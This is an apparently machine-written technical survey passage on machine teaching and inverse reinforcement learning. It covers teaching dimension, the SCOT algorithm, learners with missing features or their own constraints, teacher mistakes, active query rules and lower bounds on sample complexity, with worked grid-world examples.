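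Milli and Dragan use a small example to show that a model can be better at predicting behaviour but worse at inferring the goal behind it. The example has two goals and three behaviours, of which only one, y, occurs with both goals. In the nine observations, y occurs once with goal 1 and twice with goal 2. One model predicts the data best because it matches the frequency of every behaviour for each goal exactly, which makes y equally likely under both goals. The other model exaggerates how often y occurs with goal 2, and this happens to improve the inference. Its probability of getting all nine goals right is 4/27, compared with 1/8 for the accurate model. (The paper multiplies the 4/27 by an extra 2/3, which would reverse the comparison.) The accurate model does worse only because the robot assumes that both goals are equally common, when goal 2 occurs twice as often in the data. With the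 right proportions it would do better. The example therefore shows that errors can cancel out, which is a weak reason to prefer a less accurate model of people.

Ho and colleagues (2018) showed 464 routes from the same experiment to new participants, who had to judge which colours were safe. Some were told that the person in the demonstration was trying to show them this. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) analyses the results further. Seeing a route from someone who was trying to show the safe colours multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, and knowing that it was a demonstration multiplied them by 1.14, so the teacher's effort mattered more than the learner's awareness of it. Both papers describe these figures as increases in accuracy, but they are odds ratios. From 70% correct, they would mean about 78% and 73%.

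If people made the pedagogic robot's mistake, telling them that someone was teaching should have made them do worse when that person was only doing the task. There was no sign of this, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small loss. People may keep both interpretations in mind. The 2020 paper models such an observer, who infers the reward and the demonstrator's intention together. Given the human routes, the model assigned a significantly higher probability to teaching when the person had been showing. But the failure of Milli and Dragan's mixture suggests that allowing for both kinds of person isn't enough if real people fit neither description well.

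Feedback from the teacher can also limit the harm when a learner misreads a demonstration. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained pairs of simulated robot arms on 35 goals involving three blocks. Suppose the red and green blocks are close together and the goal is to have blue next to green. A naive teacher might move blue to green, which leaves blue near red as well, whereas a pedagogical teacher moves green to blue, away from red. The learner guesses the goal, the teacher confirms or rejects the guess, and the learner discards any demonstration that it misread.

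The learner in this system earns an extra reward whenever it can infer its own goal from its own movements, which makes it better at inferring the teacher's goal from the teacher's movements. Its side of the cooperation does not depend on assuming that the teacher is good. Pairs in which both robots had this kind of training learned faster than standard pairs, especially from few demonstrations. But neither the teacher nor the learner was human, and the teacher answered yes or no after each guess, information that a BIO-IRL learner never receives.

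### Does teaching dimension belong to the task?

A cooperative learner, which expects good teaching, can need fewer demonstrations than an ordinary learner for the same task. In the six-cell grid with a grey weight of −2, an ordinary learner needs two state-action pairs, "left" from the top-right cell and "left" from the bottom-middle cell. After the bottom-middle pair alone, only two policies remain, apart from ties. From the top-right cell, one goes around grey and the other goes through it. A cooperative learner needs only the bottom-middle pair, because it can infer that a teacher of the first policy would have shown "down" from the top-right cell.

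With a grey weight of −4, both learners need one pair. The task with mild grey is therefore twice as hard as the one with severe grey for an ordinary learner, but no harder for a cooperative one. So the ranking of tasks by teaching dimension can change with the learner, even if the environment and features stay the same.

Brown and Niekum mention that research in learning theory has found dramatic reductions of this kind. Goldman and Kearns's class of 1,001 concepts shows why. An ordinary learner needs 1,000 examples to learn the concept that includes every instance. Each of the other concepts excludes one instance, and a teacher of that concept would show it. A learner who knows this can conclude from a single positive example that nothing is excluded. Showing more true examples would never mislead this learner, so the method is not a secret code of the kind that Goldman and Kearns wanted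 to prevent.

The smallest set of demonstrations may also be the wrong one when the learner is a person. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes two studies in which people watched an agent in simple grid worlds and then predicted its path in new ones. In one of these worlds, a robot delivers packages and avoids mud if the detour is short. Extra patches of mud that don't affect the robot's choices leave the constraints unchanged, so SCOT may select demonstrations that include them. But people did better on difficult tests when the demonstrations were visually simple and highlighted what had changed from one to the next. Showing easier demonstrations before SCOT's had no strong effect. The studies therefore give better evidence that people need different demonstrations from SCOT's than that they need more of them.

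Teaching dimension therefore depends on both the task and the learner, and for a cooperative learner it also depends on the teacher. A cooperative learner can learn from fewer demonstrations only if the teacher chooses them in the way it expects, and it can be confidently wrong if the teacher doesn't. An ordinary teaching set is safer because it works for any learner that keeps to the consistent region and avoids ties, whatever the learner believes about the teacher. The ordinary teaching dimension is thus an upper limit on the number of demonstrations a cooperative learner needs, though it can be very loose.

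## When teacher and learner differ in features, goals or errors

The counts so far, such as one state-action pair for the six-cell grid and about 17 for a random 9-by-9 grid, depend on several assumptions about the teacher and the learner. If an assumption fails, the teacher may need more demonstrations, or there may be no set of demonstrations that is sure to work.

| Premise | If it fails | Effect on exact teaching |
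|---|---|---|
| The learner knows every feature that affects the reward | It may have no way to express the teacher's reward | Often impossible until the teacher supplies the missing feature |
| The reward is a weighted sum of those features | The same | The same |
| The learner knows the transition rules | It infers the wrong weights | Often still possible in the same environment, but the reward may fail elsewhere |
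| The learner is willing and able to do what the teacher does | It settles for something else | Impossible, though the teacher can aim for the best policy the learner accepts |
| The learner enforces every inequality at once | It adjusts its weights a little after each demonstration | More demonstrations, and the learner only approaches the target |
| The teacher makes no mistakes | Some inequalities are false | Can be impossible for a strict learner; takes more demonstrations for one that allows for errors |

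*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) still uses these premises, modeling even human learners as IRL learners who turn each demonstration into half-space constraints on a linear reward.

### Features the learner cannot see

Suppose a learner in the six-cell grid can count cells but cannot tell white from grey, so its reward has a single weight u for every cell. The teacher, whose weights are (−1, −4), goes down from the top-right cell. If u were negative, the teacher would have taken the shortest way out, through grey. If u were positive, it would have walked into the wall to stay in the grid. Only u = 0 fits the demonstration, and it makes every policy optimal.

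Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure how much such a gap matters. Their learner sees Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where A is a matrix that can drop features or mix them together. With the teacher's weights w scaled to length 1, the teaching risk is

ρ = max w·v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1.

Here v is a change in feature counts that the learner cannot see, and ρ is the largest effect that such a change of length 1 can have on the teacher's reward. ρ is 0 if the learner sees everything that matters to the teacher and 1 if it sees none of it. The colour-blind learner has A = (1, 1) and cannot see a swap of white for grey, so v = (1, −1)/√2 and ρ is about 0.51.

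The learner in this model copies the teacher's feature counts as far as it can see them. From the top-right cell, the teacher's discounted count is 4.10 cells. The colour-blind learner can match this exactly by stepping onto grey and loitering there before it leaves. Its true counts are then (1.66, 2.44) instead of (4.10, 0), and its return is −11.41 instead of −4.10. The loss of 7.32 equals the teaching risk times the distance between the two sets of counts, times the length of the teacher's original weight vector. In general, Haug and colleagues prove that

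difference in return < δ/σ + ρD.

In this formula, δ limits the mismatch in the counts that the learner can see, σ is the smallest factor by which A scales a difference at right angles to those the learner cannot see, and D is the largest distance between the feature counts of any two policies. If the risk is small, a learner that imitates well must do nearly as well as the teacher. But in tests on 20-by-20 grids, learners often did well even when the risk was high, especially when γ was close to 1, because with little discounting a learner needs to know only one rewarding place, even a distant one.

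Haug and colleagues also prove that if the teaching risk ρ is above 0, the teacher's optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express (the zero reward has to be an exception, since it makes every policy optimal). The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature counts has a smooth boundary. This is never true of a task with finitely many states and actions and at least two features, because its set of feature counts has flat faces and corners. In such a task, a missing feature often makes good behaviour look bad, but not always. In the six-cell grid with a grey weight of −2, for example, the colour-blind learner's teaching risk is 0.32, but the teacher always takes a shortest way out, which is optimal under a reward the learner can express, −1 per cell.

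A teacher who knows about the gap may do better by demonstrating suboptimal behaviour. In an example from the same paper, five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can recognise only the middle cell. The optimal policy is to go right and then alternate between the last two cells. The learner cannot distinguish this from the mirror-image policy, which leads to the two worst cells. With γ = 0.9 and a random start, its return is either 6.20 or −6.20, depending on which policy it adopts. If the teacher instead goes to the middle and alternates between the third and fourth cells, the learner's return is either 2.09 or −2.09. The second demonstration has a better worst case, but a learner that chose between the mirror images with equal probability would average zero after either demonstration.

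The more direct remedy is to teach the missing features. In each round of Haug and colleagues' algorithm, TRGREEDY, the teacher picks the feature from a fixed list that lowers the teaching risk most, the learner adds it to the features it observes, and the learner then imitates the demonstrations again. The list has to be limited, since a teacher who could explain any feature would just explain the reward. On a grid with a few valuable regions and a few obstacles, the algorithm usually taught one of the valuable regions first. In 100 random grids with 70 teachable features each, it did better than teaching features at random. It did slightly worse than a method that simulated the learner's progress with every candidate feature, but that method was much slower and required knowledge of the learner's algorithm.

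The colour-blind learner needs one such lesson, after which the usual single pair is enough. The teaching dimension counts only the pair, even though the pair doesn't work without the lesson.

### Rewards that are not weighted sums, and wrong dynamics

A learner can see every feature and still be unable to combine them as the teacher does. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze et al., 2019) gives an example from a simulated driving task. Driving in the lane reserved for high-occupancy vehicles earns a reward of 1, or −5 if police are present. A learner that can only use a weighted sum of features would have to give police a weight of −6, which would also lower the reward in the ordinary lane, where the teacher doesn't penalize their presence.

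A learner with a linear reward made no progress on this task with either of the two teachers tested. One of them kept choosing the task on which the learner was doing worst. It therefore gave demonstrations of the unlearnable task again and again, and the learner ended up worse overall than with randomly chosen demonstrations. The difficulty disappeared when the learner could add the square of a second weighted sum. For example, with "lane" and "police" equal to 1 when present and 0 otherwise,

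−2 × lane − 3 × police + 3 × (lane − police)²

gives 1 for the lane alone, 0 for police alone and −5 for both. A single extra feature for "police in the reserved lane" would have done the same, so this is really another case of a missing feature.

Wrong beliefs about the dynamics can instead lead the learner to rule out the true weight, even when the teacher acts optimally. Suppose grey has a weight of −3 and white −1, and the learner believes that each step left along the bottom row of the six-cell grid succeeds only half the time. The detour then seems longer to the learner than it is. When the teacher takes it, the learner concludes that grey's weight is at most −3.68, which excludes the true value. With correct beliefs, it would have concluded that the weight is at most −2.54.

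The learner still behaves correctly in this grid. It plans with the same false belief it used to infer the reward, so the two errors cancel and it takes the detour. But if it corrects that belief or uses the reward elsewhere, it will go too far out of its way to avoid grey.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, mainly treat IRL as a way of finding out what someone wants, where the reward itself has to be right. Their analysis suggests that very mild errors in the learner's model of the demonstrator can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They also cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that being wrong about which options the demonstrator had can be catastrophic for the learner. If a demonstrator takes a longer route because a door is locked, a learner that doesn't know about the lock may infer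 that the demonstrator dislikes the room behind it.

### Learners with goals of their own

A learner may fully understand the reward and still choose not to follow the demonstration. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) mentions a cooking robot that shows a vegetarian how to roast a chicken. In the paper's formal example, the learner collects objects on a grid, where stars are worth 1 and pluses 0.9. Each object reappears as soon as it is collected, so the best policy is to go to the nearest star and stay there. But there are green cells near the stars, and the learner insists on keeping away from them.

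A teacher who ignores this demonstrates going to a star. The learner looks for the permitted policy whose feature counts are closest to the demonstrated ones, and the closest permitted policy can be a poor one. A learner-aware teacher first finds the best policy that the learner will accept, and demonstrates that. The benefit is

(highest return of any permitted policy) − (return of the permitted policy closest to the optimal demonstration),

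which is never negative, because the second policy is also one of the permitted ones.

Tschiatschek and colleagues tested five learners on ten random 10-by-10 grids, using a softer version in which the learner weighs its own preferences against imitation. A learner with no preferences earned about 8.0 with either teacher. A learner that avoided green near the stars earned 0.01 with the ordinary teacher and 7.20 with the learner-aware one. The ordinary teacher failed because it never collected a plus, so its demonstrations gave the learner no evidence that pluses were worth anything. The 7.20 is 90% of 8.0, which would be expected if the learner collected pluses instead of stars. The learner with the most dislikes earned 0.00 with the ordinary teacher and 1.30 with the learner-aware one.

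More demonstrations of the optimal policy would not have helped. Exact teaching is impossible here because the learner will not follow the teacher's policy. The definition of policy loss also has to change to compare the learner with the best policy it would accept. Under the original definition, the loss is 10% in the easier case and 84% in the hardest, even with the learner-aware teacher.

If the teacher does not know the learner's constraints and gets no feedback, it can generally do no better than ignore them. With feedback, it can demonstrate a policy, see how the learner responds, and use the difference between the two to rule out some of the possible constraints. For m linear constraints and d reward features, one such method is guaranteed to finish in a number of rounds that grows at most as mᵈ, so with three features, doubling the constraints could mean eight times as many rounds.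 In the experiments, however, this method and a simpler one soon did almost as well as a teacher who knew the constraints from the start.

### Learners who revise after each demonstration

SCOT gives the learner a complete set of demonstrations and assumes that it enforces all their inequalities. The learner that Kamalaruban and colleagues study sees one trajectory at a time and adjusts its weights after each:

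new weights = old weights + η × (μ(demonstration) − μ(learner's own policy)).

Both feature counts start from the same state, and η is a small learning rate. Suppose a learner in the six-cell grid nearly always cuts through grey, and the teacher demonstrates the detour. The learner lowers its weight on grey by about 0.9η. A strict learner would immediately rule out every mild weight on grey, but this learner may need to see the same trajectory many times.

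An omniscient teacher, who knows the learner's weights and update rule, can choose the demonstration that brings the weights closest to a target. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that with such a teacher, the number of demonstrations needed grows only as log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted loss, so each tenfold reduction in ε adds a fixed number of demonstrations. A strict learner needs only a finite teaching set even when ε = 0.

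The guarantee requires that, at every step, the teacher has a trajectory that pushes the weights almost exactly towards the target. For eight features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, η = 0.1 and rewards of magnitude up to 10, the permitted deviation is below 10⁻²¹, which real trajectories would meet only by coincidence. The experiments are better evidence that interactive teaching works. In the driving task, a teacher that knew nothing about the update rule, and only tested the learner from time to time, taught it much faster than random demonstrations did.

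Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, found a simpler rule for choosing the next trajectory. They define the difficulty score of a trajectory ξ for a policy π as

Ψ(ξ) = 1 / ∏ π(a | s),

where the product covers all the state-action pairs in the trajectory. If the learner would go down from the top-right cell with a probability of 5%, demonstrating that move has a difficulty score of 20 for the learner. The teacher chooses the trajectory with the highest ratio of the learner's score to the teacher's own. In other words, it demonstrates what it would readily do itself and the learner would be least likely to do.

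This measure of difficulty differs from Brown and Niekum's. It is defined for one demonstration and one policy, and it changes as the learner improves. It also depends on the demonstration's length. Ten moves that the learner would make with 80% probability each have a joint score of 9.3, which is higher than the score for a single move at 20%. This doesn't affect the driving experiments, because every road takes ten steps.

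Yengera and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations their rule needs also grows as log(1/ε) for a maximum-entropy learner. The teacher has to see the learner's current policy but doesn't have to know how the learner updates it. In the driving task, the rule outperformed the omniscient teacher, which tried to steer the learner to one fixed set of weights and did badly when the reward was non-linear. The rule also consistently outperformed SCOT, which gave its prepared set of demonstrations and then random ones.

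SCOT's poor result shows how much a teaching set depends on its learner. SCOT's demonstrations supply constraints that a strict learner needs to see only once. A learner that takes small steps may need the same lesson repeatedly and can also lose skills it has already acquired. Yengera and colleagues' teacher detected such losses and went back to the earlier task.

### When the teacher sees little of the learner

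These interactive methods rely on a good view of the learner. Kamalaruban and colleagues' teacher tested it five times on each of 40 roads, or 200 trajectories per test. Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023), in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, allow the teacher to see just one of the learner's trajectories per round. In each round:

1. The teacher picks the starting state where its estimate of the learner's policy could be most badly wrong.
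2. The learner drives from there, and the teacher uses IRL to update its estimate of what the learner is trying to do.
3. The teacher picks a demonstration by the ratio of difficulty scores.

The roles therefore reverse in the second step, where the teacher infers the learner's reward. The table gives the average number of rounds before the learner's policy loss fell below a threshold. Each round had one demonstrated trajectory.

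| Teacher | Loss below 2 | Loss below 1 | Loss below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| One learner trajectory per round, random start | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| One learner trajectory per round, chosen start | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| Full knowledge of the learner's policy | 5 | 11 | 27 |

With limited feedback, the teacher needed about half as many demonstrations as random teaching. But each round also requires a trajectory from the learner. If observing one takes as much effort as giving a demonstration, the totals to compare are 16, 38 and 92 trajectories, almost the same as for random teaching. The method is therefore worthwhile mainly when giving a demonstration takes much more effort than watching the learner.

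A fifth teacher used standard algorithms in the first two steps and needed 31, 54 and 102 rounds, more than random teaching did. Those algorithms assume that all the learner's trajectories come from one fixed policy, but a learner's policy changes during teaching. Zayanov and colleagues improved on them by giving older trajectories less weight. Despite the paper's title, the learner in the experiment copied actions rather than inferring a reward, so the results may differ for a true IRL learner.

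### A single mistake by the teacher

A strict learner never discards an inequality, so one mistake can permanently rule out the true reward. Suppose the teacher's weights are (−1, −4) but the teacher accidentally goes left from the top-right cell. The learner infers that 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≤ 0, which excludes the true weights. If the teacher then correctly goes down from the same cell, the learner keeps both inequalities and concludes that the two routes tie exactly.

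Bumping into the wall is even worse. It implies that staying on white is at least as good as leaving, so w₀ ≥ 0. Together with the constraints from correct demonstrations, this leaves only the direction (0, −1), under which walking into the wall forever is optimal.

If each state-action pair has a 1% chance of being wrong, a teaching set of 17 pairs has about a 16% chance of containing at least one mistake. Collecting 17 particular pairs by random sampling might take 280 draws, which would have a 94% chance of containing at least one. But small teaching sets tend to include states where two options are nearly equal, and people are more likely to choose wrongly there.

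Larian and colleagues model such mistakes as Ho and colleagues do, with action probabilities proportional to exp(βQ). The half-space constraints appear only in the limit as β goes to infinity. With β = 5, the teacher makes a mistake 9.6% of the time in the top-right cell, the most informative state in the grid, and 2.6% of the time in the bottom-middle cell, the next most informative white one.

A learner who uses this model can recover from mistakes in the demonstrations, provided that the model describes those mistakes roughly right. Suppose the learner knows that grey is either −4 or −2, considers both equally likely, and sees only moves from the top-right cell. Each "down" multiplies the odds in favour of −4 by about 12, while one mistaken "left" divides them by about 680. To be 95% sure of the right answer, the learner needs two correct pairs if there are no mistakes and four if there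 is one.

### Learning from demonstrators who are never optimal

Some recent work keeps the inequalities but loosens them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) combines an optimal expert with others who are imperfect by a known amount. The extra experts can significantly shrink the set of compatible rewards, but inference becomes statistically harder than with one expert.

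Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal expert. Each demonstrator k comes with a declared limit εₖ on how far their behaviour falls short of optimal. The learner keeps every reward under which

(best possible return) − (return of demonstrator k) ≤ εₖ for every k.

When εₖ = 0, this is the usual requirement that the demonstrator be optimal. Rescaling the reward would also rescale the loss, so Kim and colleagues require the rewards for all state-action pairs to be non-negative and sum to 1.

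In the six-cell grid, a poor demonstrator can be as informative as a perfect one. To fix the scale, suppose the learner knows that white is −1. A demonstrator starts in the top-right cell, bumps into the wall once and then takes the detour, for a return of −4.69. If the learner knows that the loss is at most its true value, 0.59, it can infer that no route returns more than −4.10. The route through grey therefore returns at most −4.10, so grey is at most −2.54, which is the same limit that a perfect demonstration gives.

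The result depends heavily on the declared loss. If it is 0.7, the limit on grey loosens to −2.42. If it is 0.5, no weight on grey satisfies the inequality, because the detour already achieves a return of −4.10. Kim and colleagues have to assume that the declared limits are never too small. When the limits are unknown, they suggest starting with large values and lowering them while checking performance. They note that Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), among others, instead estimate each demonstrator's expertise from the data, but this requires a probabilistic model of how people make mistakes.

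Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees. In the first, the learner gets close to the right set of rewards if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal behaviour and their declared losses are small. In the second, all the demonstrators may be poor, as long as every seriously wrong reward is excluded by at least one demonstrator's constraint. This requires demonstrators with different weaknesses and declared losses close to the true ones.

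The experiment used 20-by-20 grids with 20 shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew only one shortcut and gave 100 trajectories. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the error of the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The error of a maximum-entropy method fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes. With 20 demonstrators, the learner saw 2,000 trajectories, far more than a teacher who knew all the shortcuts would need to give.

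The error in that test is how far behaviour that is optimal under the true reward falls short of the best possible return under the learned reward. This is the reverse of policy loss, and a constant reward would have zero error. Kim and colleagues' method avoids constant rewards by choosing the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a deliberately bad policy, but the error does not measure how well an agent would behave using the learned reward.

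Their second experiment is more convincing on this point. Five demonstrators each knew how to use a different one of five arithmetic tools and made errors with the rest. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned from them to score solutions and was tested on how often it preferred a correct solution to one that was nearly correct. A constant reward would score 50%. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%. The feasible-set method's score rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with all five, so it still favoured the wrong solution about a quarter of the time even when every tool had a demonstrator who could use it.

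## Optimal teaching as a lower bound on learning from demonstrations

Most learners never have a teacher who has worked out the best demonstrations. They watch whatever an expert happens to do, or ask for a demonstration when they are unsure. Brown and Niekum argue that the teaching dimension matters for these learners too, as a lower bound on the number of demonstrations they need. The argument has four steps:

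1. A teacher who knows the reward can give any set of optimal demonstrations.
2. A learner who asks questions, or just watches, also ends up with some set of optimal demonstrations.
3. If that set is enough for the learner, the teacher could have given the same set.
4. So the learner needs at least as many demonstrations as the smallest teaching set contains.

Learning a threshold on a line fits this pattern. A learner needs two examples if a teacher chooses them, about 10 if it asks questions, and about 1,000 if it only watches.

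### Where the argument can fail

Step 2 assumes that the learner receives only demonstrations and cannot choose from a wider set of them than the teacher can. If the teacher can start demonstrations only in certain states but the learner can ask about any state, the learner may need fewer than the best teacher would have to give.

Step 3 depends on what "enough" means. Suppose the grey cell in the six-cell grid has a weight of −2, so that the teaching dimension is two state-action pairs. A learner that always picks the middle of the remaining wedge needs only one pair, "left" from the bottom-middle cell, to get the teacher's policy. To reach zero loss, the learner only has to choose one good reward, not rule out every bad one. A learner whose prior happens to favor a good reward might need no demonstrations.

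The same learner fails if grey is −4, because it sees the same pair and still goes through grey. In general, if two rewards fit the demonstrations seen so far and no policy is optimal under both, a learner that stops then will be wrong under one of them. Ties aside, a learner that must succeed on every task therefore cannot stop until it has a teaching set. The bound holds for that learner on each task. Other learners can use fewer demonstrations than the bound on some tasks, but only by failing on others.

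Even where the bound holds, it can be very loose. In Goldman and Kearns's class of 1,000 concepts that each exclude a different instance, a teacher needs one example, but a learner who asks about one instance at a time may need to ask 999 questions. Each answer of "included" eliminates only one concept.

### SCOT's count is not quite the bound

Brown and Niekum describe SCOT's demonstrations both as a lower bound for learners who ask questions and as an approximation to the best possible sequence of queries. They are an approximation but not a lower bound, because SCOT is greedy. For 20-step trajectories with four possible moves, the guarantee given earlier allows it to choose up to about 4.7 times the minimum number. If SCOT chooses 10 trajectories, this proves only that no set of two would cover the constraints, so a learner might still succeed with five.

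SCOT can also choose too few demonstrations, because it computes its inequalities from the teacher's whole policy, most of which the learner has not seen. Suppose a teacher can go right, along a path with one red and one blue cell, or left, to a fork with two red cells on one branch and two blue cells on the other. All the routes have the same length. The teacher prefers red and goes left. A learner who knows that the teacher will then take the red branch can infer that red is at least as good as blue, but one who has seen only the move left can't, since a teacher who preferred blue would also have gone left.

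To SCOT, "left" at the start and "red" at the fork supply the same inequality, so it may pick "left" and stop. A full trajectory would show the choice at the fork as well. But if chance decides which of two such forks the agent reaches, SCOT may settle for one trajectory when the learner needs two. (In the six-cell grid this makes no difference, apart from ties.)

The size of the smallest cover is still a lower bound for a learner that must always succeed. If the demonstrations leave a binding constraint uncovered, a reward just on the other side of it explains them equally well but leads to a different policy. Proving a bound would require solving the set cover problem exactly or dividing SCOT's count by its approximation factor.

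### Three ways to choose a question

Brown and Niekum used SCOT as a benchmark for active IRL, in which the learner chooses the state where each demonstration starts. They generated 100 random 10-by-10 grids, gave each cell one of 10 features and set γ to 0.95. Each demonstration was an optimal trajectory of 20 steps, so one demonstration could show the right action in up to a fifth of the cells. After each demonstration, the learner used Bayesian IRL to find the most probable reward, and Brown and Niekum measured the policy loss.

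They compared random questions with three rules:

- **Entropy** (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009): ask about the state where the learner is least certain which action is best.
- **Information gain** (Cui and Niekum, 2017): ask for the trajectory that is likely to change the learner's beliefs about the reward the most.
- **Value at risk** (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2018): for each state, calculate how much the learner's current policy would lose under each reward it still considers possible. Take the loss that has only a 5% chance of being exceeded, and ask about the state where this figure is highest.

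In the six-cell grid, entropy and value at risk can lead the learner to ask about different cells. Suppose the learner gives grey a 90% chance of being −2 and a 10% chance of being −30, and therefore plans to go through it from the top-right cell. If grey is −30, this plan loses 24.7. Because 10% is above the 5% cutoff, the value at risk is also 24.7, and the learner asks about that cell. The entropy there is only 0.47 bits. It would be 1 bit in a cell where two actions were equally likely to be best, so a learner using entropy would ask there first, even if the wrong choice lost only 0.01. Value at risk can also miss a large loss, since it would be zero if the learner gave −30 only a 3% chance.

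All three rules performed similarly for the first few questions. Later, information gain and value at risk did better than entropy, which ended up no better than random. Lopes and colleagues had already found this for entropy in complex tasks. Entropy probably did poorly because it does not account for how much reward a wrong action would lose. Value at risk came close to SCOT, and Brown and Niekum concluded that it was approaching the lower bound.

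That conclusion goes a little too far. The experiment measured policy loss after each question, whereas SCOT orders its demonstrations by how many constraints they cover. The three trajectories that would reduce the loss most may not be SCOT's first three, and the experiment did not include a search for them. The value-at-risk rule targets loss directly, so it may have come close to SCOT partly because SCOT isn't optimal by this measure. Still, on these grids, a learner that used this rule to choose its questions did almost as well as one taught by an algorithm that was given the true reward.

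### What statistical bounds count

The results so far assume that the learner knows the transition rules and that each demonstration shows with certainty that an action is optimal. Statistical work on IRL usually drops at least one of these assumptions. The resulting numbers are much larger, but many of them are not numbers of demonstrations.

The simplest case is a learner who watches an expert and waits for every relevant state to come up. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* gives a number of trajectories that is enough. If the expert visits n states and the rarest appears in a fraction p of trajectories, the learner will see them all with probability at least 1 − δ after

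(1/p) × log(n/δ)

trajectories. For 81 states, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is about 148. A teacher who could start in the rarest state would need one trajectory to show it.

*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) proves that the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as n log n, where n is the number of states. In the problems used for the proof, there are two actions and the same one is always optimal. The learner is told this but not exactly where the other action leads, which it must infer from a long run through the states before it can find a reward that fits. With 1,000 states, it fails at least half the time if the run has only 800 steps. The bound therefore measures the difficulty of learning the transition rules, and more demonstrations of the optimal action would not help. The method in *On the Correctness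 and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) needs on the order of n² log(nk) samples for k actions, which leaves a gap of roughly a factor of n between it and the lower bound.

The same is true of a much larger bound in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023). The learner can try any action in any state of a simulator, and has to estimate the whole set of rewards that would make the expert optimal. For 81 states, four actions, episodes of 20 steps, an error of at most 0.1 in any reward and 99% confidence, the hardest environments require at least 470,000 samples. The theorem assumes that the learner already knows the expert's policy, so all of these samples go towards learning the transition rules. In one of the hard cases, every action leads to a good or a bad state with equal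 probability, except for one action that reaches the good state slightly more often. The learner has to find that action because a reward for the good state could make it better than the expert's choice, which would rule that reward out.

In an appendix, Metelli and colleagues bound the number of samples needed when the expert's policy is unknown. If the expert takes some actions only 5% of the time, the learner needs at least about 1,800 observations in the example above. An expert takes an action only if it is optimal, so the learner needs to know whether the expert ever takes it, not how often, and the number of observations does not rise when the permitted error falls.

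*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) counts episodes instead of simulator samples. The learner either receives a fixed set of recorded episodes, labelled with the expert's actions, or explores for itself. In both settings, halving the permitted error quadruples the minimum number of episodes. The experts in the paper's hard cases never act at random, so one visit to a state reveals the expert's action there. The extra episodes must therefore be needed, again, to learn the transition rules.

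Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL from recorded episodes is "no harder than standard RL", because their algorithm needs about as much data as ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from a factor for handling many rewards at once. This claim is limited because their learner outputs the whole set of possible rewards, so it doesn't have to resolve the ambiguity that a teaching set is meant to reduce.

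Two newer results do count demonstrations. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives separate lower bounds for the expert's demonstrations and the learner's interactions with the environment. The minimum number of demonstrations depends on how much the expert's return varies between episodes. The minimum number of interactions depends on both this variation and how many different transition rules the learner considers possible.

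*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) assumes that the learner knows the environment but the expert is noisy, taking better actions more often but not always. The learner infers the weights from how often the expert takes each route. After n random trajectories, the squared error in the weights is proportional to k/n, where k is the number of features. When transitions are certain and the model of the expert is correct, no method can do much better. Earlier guarantees for IRL, which concerned how well the learner imitates the expert, improved only as 1/√n, so reducing the error tenfold took 100 times as many trajectories rather than 10 times as many.

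For eight features, their formula gives about 400 trajectories to reach a KL divergence of 0.01, a standard measure of how much the expert's and the learner's trajectories differ. Reaching 0.005 takes 800 and, unlike in exact teaching, no finite number reduces the error to zero.

The table shows how each lower bound grows, leaving out constant factors.

| Source | What it counts | What the learner must find out | Minimum grows as |
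|---|---|---|---|
| Komanduru and Honorio | Steps in one run | Transition rules | S log S |
| Metelli and colleagues, known policy | Simulator samples | Transition rules | H²SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε² |
| Metelli and colleagues, unknown policy | Simulator samples | Which actions the expert ever takes | S log(1/δ)/log(1/(1 − q)) |
| Zhao and colleagues, recorded data | Episodes | Transition rules | H²SC × min(S, A)/ε² |
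| Zhao and colleagues, exploration | Episodes | Transition rules | H³SA × min(S, A)/ε² |
| *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* | Demonstrations (interactions separately) | How to match the expert's return | σ²/ε² |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | Trajectories from a noisy expert | Reward weights | k/ε² |

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure. C is higher when the recorded data cover the relevant states poorly, q is the probability of the expert's rarest action, σ² is the variance of the expert's return and k is the number of features. Some of the errors are in rewards or weights and others are differences in return, so they are not all on the same scale.

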